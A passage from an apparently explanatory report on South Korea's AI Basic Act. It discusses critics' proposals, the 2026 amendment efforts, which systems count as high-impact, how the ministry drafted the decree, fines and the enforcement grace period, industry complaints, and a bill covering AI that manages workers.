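The first level is data. Workers should know if an AI system learns from their conversations with customers, and should be able to keep their data out of the training. The second is the algorithm. A person should be able to get an explanation, refuse the system and use an alternative, and companies should keep records that a regulator can inspect. Chang's example is again Iruda, whose developer told the data protection authority that it had not kept count of the children under 14 in its data. The third level is the long-term effect on a field, such as call-centre work becoming faster and more mechanical. Explaining a single decision would not reveal this change, so Chang wants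 unions and specialists in each field to have a say.

This would require separate laws for areas such as health and employment, because in Chang's view a framework act will never regulate much. She also admits that it is still unclear how an individual's right to refuse would work in a system that operates on whole populations at once.

Park identifies nearly the same problem as Chang, but from the opposite political side. He compares AI rules to environmental law, which protects everyone pollution may reach, not only the polluter's customers. He also thinks the organisation that makes the final decision, here C, should be responsible for human oversight of decisions about people's rights.

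But Park wants fewer general duties. He would drop those that resellers like B can't usefully carry out, and stop asking developers to monitor systems that other companies run. He would leave disputes between A and C to contract law, and the protection of ordinary subscribers to consumer law. For other problems, he prefers rules for particular uses of AI, since harm from hiring software has more in common with other unfair hiring than with an accident in a self-driving car.

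Chang and Park both want more laws for specific fields. Chang wants these laws to add rights that the Act lacks, while Park wants them to replace overlapping general rules. If lawmakers cut back the Act before they write good rules on hiring, D could end up with even less protection than now.

### Attempts to change the law in 2026

Item 34 of the February 2026 national AI action plan addresses this problem. In it, the strategy council says that the Act's regulatory provisions are not clear, fair or workable enough, and that it first considered postponing them. The council tells the ministry to set up a body by mid-2026 to prepare amendments and discuss them with the Assembly. According to Park, whose subcommittee drafted an early version of this request, the amendments are meant to correct the misplaced protection, so that duties now owed to users would be owed to affected persons instead.

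Item 34 also follows Park's preference for sector-specific law. The council wants the ministries responsible for high-impact fields to update their own laws before the science ministry removes overlapping duties under the Act. This order is better for D than simply cutting the Act back, but the item does not require the updated laws to include a right to an explanation or a remedy.

The ministry set up a study group of about 50 people in late March, with three subgroups: academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. Lee Na-yeon (2026) of ZDNet Korea reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* that a smaller working group began turning its discussions into draft clauses in September. It may write two or more versions of a clause where opinions are sharply divided. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

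The critics therefore have a formal place in the process this time, which they say they lacked when the Act was written. Their influence may still be limited, because the National Information Society Agency, which runs the working group, also helped write the guideline that made C a user. Offering alternative clauses would at least show the Assembly where the disagreement lies, but it would leave the hardest choice to lawmakers.

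A separate bill, filed on 2 September 2026 by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other lawmakers, would give people rights they could use themselves. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reports in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* that everyone could demand an explanation of an AI decision, object to it, have it reviewed and ask for a remedy. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could issue corrective orders.

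This comes closer than Item 34 to what Chang and the four groups have asked for, but Cha designed the bill as a special law for public services and citizens' rights, alongside the AI Basic Act. It could help a welfare claimant or an applicant rejected by a public institution. It is less clear whether it would help someone rejected by a private employer, even though the bill covers employment. When Kim reported on the bill, it had been filed but the Assembly had not yet examined it.

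## Who decides which AI systems are covered, and what happens to companies that break the rules?

The Assembly listed the areas in which AI can count as high-impact, but the Ministry of Science and ICT largely decides which systems in those areas qualify, and it has read the list narrowly. A company that neglects its duties for a high-impact system faces a fine only if it then ignores an order from the ministry. The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines until at least January 2027.

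### The list and its gaps

Besides having a potentially significant effect on people, a high-impact system must operate in an area that Article 2 lists. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten areas:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- healthcare services
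- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

A last clause lets the government add areas by decree.

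Chang and colleagues consider this narrower than the EU's list and name seven uses it may leave out: biometric analysis outside criminal investigations, emotion recognition, influencing elections, rulings and decisions by courts or government agencies, the use of state power in investigations and prosecutions, running communications networks, and product safety.

The list's clause on rights and obligations gives hiring and lending only as examples, so it could also cover emotion recognition in a job interview. The clause on public bodies should cover many decisions by government agencies. But nothing on the list could be read to cover election campaigns, or a shop that identifies its customers by their faces.

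Workplace surveillance is another gap. In August 2025 Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics called them a tool for monitoring workers. Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in the business newspaper Hankyung that the robots would probably fall outside the high-impact duties, because the draft rules generally left out surveillance technology that does not directly endanger life or physical safety. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 2, which protects basic rights as well as life and physical safety.

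The groups also object that developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not have to disclose their training data. Chang and colleagues warn of conflicts with privacy and copyright. In the EU, these developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 34 of the Korean Act calls for an overview of training data, but only for high-impact AI and as far as technically feasible. Even this duty may soon stop applying to general-purpose models, since the strategy council wants the ministry to exclude them explicitly from the high-impact category, according to Park.

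Newspim (2026) reported in October that lawmakers had passed an amendment to the Act requiring projects to share government-funded training data through a state "AI Hub". This helps developers find data, but it does not help writers or patients find out whether a company has used their data.

### What the Act leaves to the ministry

Many of the Act's duties depend on the decree and guidelines, which the ministry drafts.

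| What the Act leaves open | How the decree and guidelines fill it in |
|---|---|
| Further high-impact areas | The draft decree added none |
| When an effect on life, safety or rights is significant | General criteria, such as severity and frequency, with examples for each area |
| Which very large models have safety duties | Those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad, serious risks |
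| What operators of high-impact AI must do in practice | One checklist for all areas, from water plants to hiring |
| When compliance with another law is enough | A schedule of exemptions for certain sectors |

The guideline on high-impact AI mostly excludes systems in which a person takes part in the decision. In several areas, including electricity and water supply, hiring and some public services, it covers only fully automated systems. In healthcare, it covers services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene. The guideline is broader for some loan reviews, where AI need only significantly affect the outcome, and for school tests and exams.

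The day before the Act took effect, the ministry said that few current uses qualified as high-impact apart from self-driving cars at "Level 4" or above, which can drive without a person ready to take over. Park reports that the ministry described the high-impact rules as aimed at future risks. However, the decree exempts these cars, along with self-navigating ships, nuclear power facilities and digital medical products, from some or all of the operator duties if they comply with the law for their own sector.

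The ministry wanted to avoid regulating the same product twice. This makes sense for medical devices and nuclear plants, which already have specialist safety regulators. It is a weaker reason for excluding software that ranks job applicants for a manager, because no comparable regulator checks it before employers use it.

Human oversight is one of the duties for high-impact AI, but under the guideline's exclusion, a system with a person involved in the decision often doesn't count as high-impact. Adding that person can therefore free the operator from the other duties.

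The guideline covers eligibility for public services only where the decision is fully automated, so it would probably not apply to a Korean system like the Serbian welfare register that Chang and colleagues describe. That register built profiles of claimants from government databases, which were often out of date. It was not fully automated, because social workers had to review the entries. One woman still lost her benefits because the system counted donations for her daughter's funeral as regular income. Social workers could not explain to claimants why their payments had stopped.

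### How the ministry wrote the decree

In January 2025 the ministry launched a task force of about 80 experts to prepare the rules. By early April civil society groups had asked it to widen the scope of high-impact AI, add safeguards and let people they had recommended take part in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). The ministry planned to publish a draft by the end of June but missed that date, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports.

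The first draft appeared on 8 September, and draft guidelines followed on 17 September. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee mentions in a legal update more than 70 consultations with industry and civic groups. The four groups were not satisfied, and on 25 September they issued a statement calling in its title for "genuine and meaningful public consultation" (Park's translation).

Formal consultation on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December, and the Human Rights Commission published its recommendations on 21 December. *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* lists eight of them. The commission wanted the decree to define high-impact areas concretely and to include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It asked for duties that protect affected persons, and for a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure for general-purpose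 models with systemic risk. It also wanted operators to keep records for ten years instead of five and to repeat an impact assessment before any significant change to a system's functions. Finally, it sought limits on the defence exemption, because the draft let the heads of the intelligence agency, the defence ministry and the police decide which systems qualified.

The ministry did not follow the commission on the main points. It kept the threshold at 10²⁶, which no Korean model had reached when Park wrote. The final guideline narrowed the definition of high-impact AI instead of widening it, and protection for affected persons remained mostly a recommendation.

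The organisations suspected that the ministry was listening mainly to industry. They pointed to an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the deadline, but acknowledged that they did not know what participants had discussed. The timetable is better evidence that the consultation was rushed. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the public could comment on the guidelines until 21 January 2026, and the ministry published the final version the next day.

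At least one change between the draft and the final decree eased the rules for companies. Under the draft, a foreign company below the size thresholds still needed a Korean representative if the ministry had asked it for information about an incident. Under the final decree, it needs one only if it has already been fined under the Act.

Companies may mark most downloaded or shared AI output in a form that only machines can read, but the chair of the Assembly's science committee directed the ministry to require at least one visible or audible notice as well. Park sees no good reason for the notice, since users already know that they are using AI and anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture. But a visible notice, if nobody has removed it, helps people who come across the content later and may not know where it came from. For deepfakes, the decree accepts only marks that people can recognise.

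### From complaint to fine

The ministry can demand documents and send officials to investigate when it receives a report or complaint, or when it suspects that an operator has broken its duties on transparency, safety or high-impact AI. If it finds a violation, it can order the operator to stop or correct it, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety.

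Article 43 allows fines for three breaches: failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. For other breaches, the ministry has to issue an order first and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No advance notice to users | Direct fine |
| No local representative where the Act requires one | Direct fine |
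| Missing label on AI output | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| No risk management, explanation plan, user protection, human oversight or records for high-impact AI | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| No safety measures for a very large model | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| No impact assessment | No order or fine |

Chang and colleagues are therefore right that the high-impact duties carry no direct penalty. As a result, an operator can be fined straight away for leaving a notice out of its contract or manual, but not for putting a dangerous system on the market without a risk management plan.

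The maximum fine of 30 million won is far smaller than the EU's. In the EU, a company that breaks its duties for high-risk AI can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum. A large company could treat the Korean fine as a minor business expense, but obeying an order to suspend a profitable service would cost it far more.

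The EU's larger fines also take longer to come into force. Most of the EU Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and the proposed delay would postpone them to as late as December 2027.

### The grace period

The ministry has suspended most enforcement for at least a year. When it published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period for fines and was still collecting opinions on how the period should work. By January it had extended the grace period to investigations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation as the exceptions.

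Deferring investigations weakens enforcement much more than deferring fines does. Without an investigation, the ministry is unlikely to establish a violation or issue an order, so a company that neglects its high-impact duties may not have to correct the problem. The exception for human rights violations could cover many of the cases that worry the groups, such as discriminatory hiring software. But the ministry decides which cases qualify, and a rejected applicant would struggle to show discrimination before an investigation.

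The ministry defends "minimum necessary" regulation by citing international trends and the growth of the domestic industry, and argues that companies need time to prepare. During the grace period, it planned to run a support centre for questions about the law, offer expert advice and help pay for verification, certification and impact assessments. This support may help a start-up with no legal department more than an early fine would, but it is a less convincing reason to hold back investigations of large companies, which can afford their own lawyers and had a year's notice of the Act.

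In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, a former scientist on the science committee, and 13 other lawmakers proposed postponing enforcement for three years. The committee did not support the bill, and in July the ministry denied reports that it had decided on such a delay. On 1 September the Human Rights Commission objected to postponing the regulatory provisions. The duties therefore took effect on time, but the grace period gave companies part of the relief that the bill had proposed.

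### Industry's complaints about vague rules

Companies and their lobby groups say the Act is already a burden because they cannot tell what it requires. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, objected that the Act and the draft decree used the term "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted separate duties for companies that develop AI and companies that build it into their own services. BSA asked for more specific rules in October 2025 and repeated its concerns on the last day of the consultation.

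*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, called for a narrower definition of an AI system, so that the law would cover only systems that raise new problems. Korean start-ups have said that they were poorly prepared for the Act and that it burdens them too much. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation", and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example.

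The low fines do not fully answer this complaint, because a small company still has to work out whether its product is high-impact. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to reply to a company that asks, with one possible extension of another 30 days. Customers may also refuse to buy a product whose legal status is uncertain. However, the ministry's narrow guideline and the grace period have removed much of the immediate risk for companies.

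The rights groups also find the duties too vague. Chang and colleagues criticise the high-impact obligations for lacking detail. The groups and ITIF both want clearer rules, but the groups want them to cover more systems and carry direct penalties, while ITIF wants them to cover fewer systems. Making the Act more precise would not be enough to settle their disagreement.

### A bill on AI that manages workers

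Lawmakers filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, Ahn Se-jun of iNews24 reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). Some would tighten security rules, while others would relax labelling requirements, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction.

A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers would expand the high-impact list to include AI that significantly affects decisions about job placement, work allocation or personnel management. It would cover employees and others who provide labour, a category that could include delivery riders and other platform workers. The EU's high-risk list already includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or monitors their performance.

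The bill would probably cover software that assigns shifts or scores employees. Its effect on Hyundai Steel's robots is less certain, because the bill concerns decisions about workers, and a camera can monitor people without being used to make decisions. The ministry could also weaken the change by issuing guidelines that again count only fully automated decisions. As long as the ministry treats employers as users, the duties would apply to the companies that supply the software, not to the employers that use it to manage workers.

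In early August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were before the science committee. The Act already allows the government to add worker management to the list by decree, without waiting for the Assembly.
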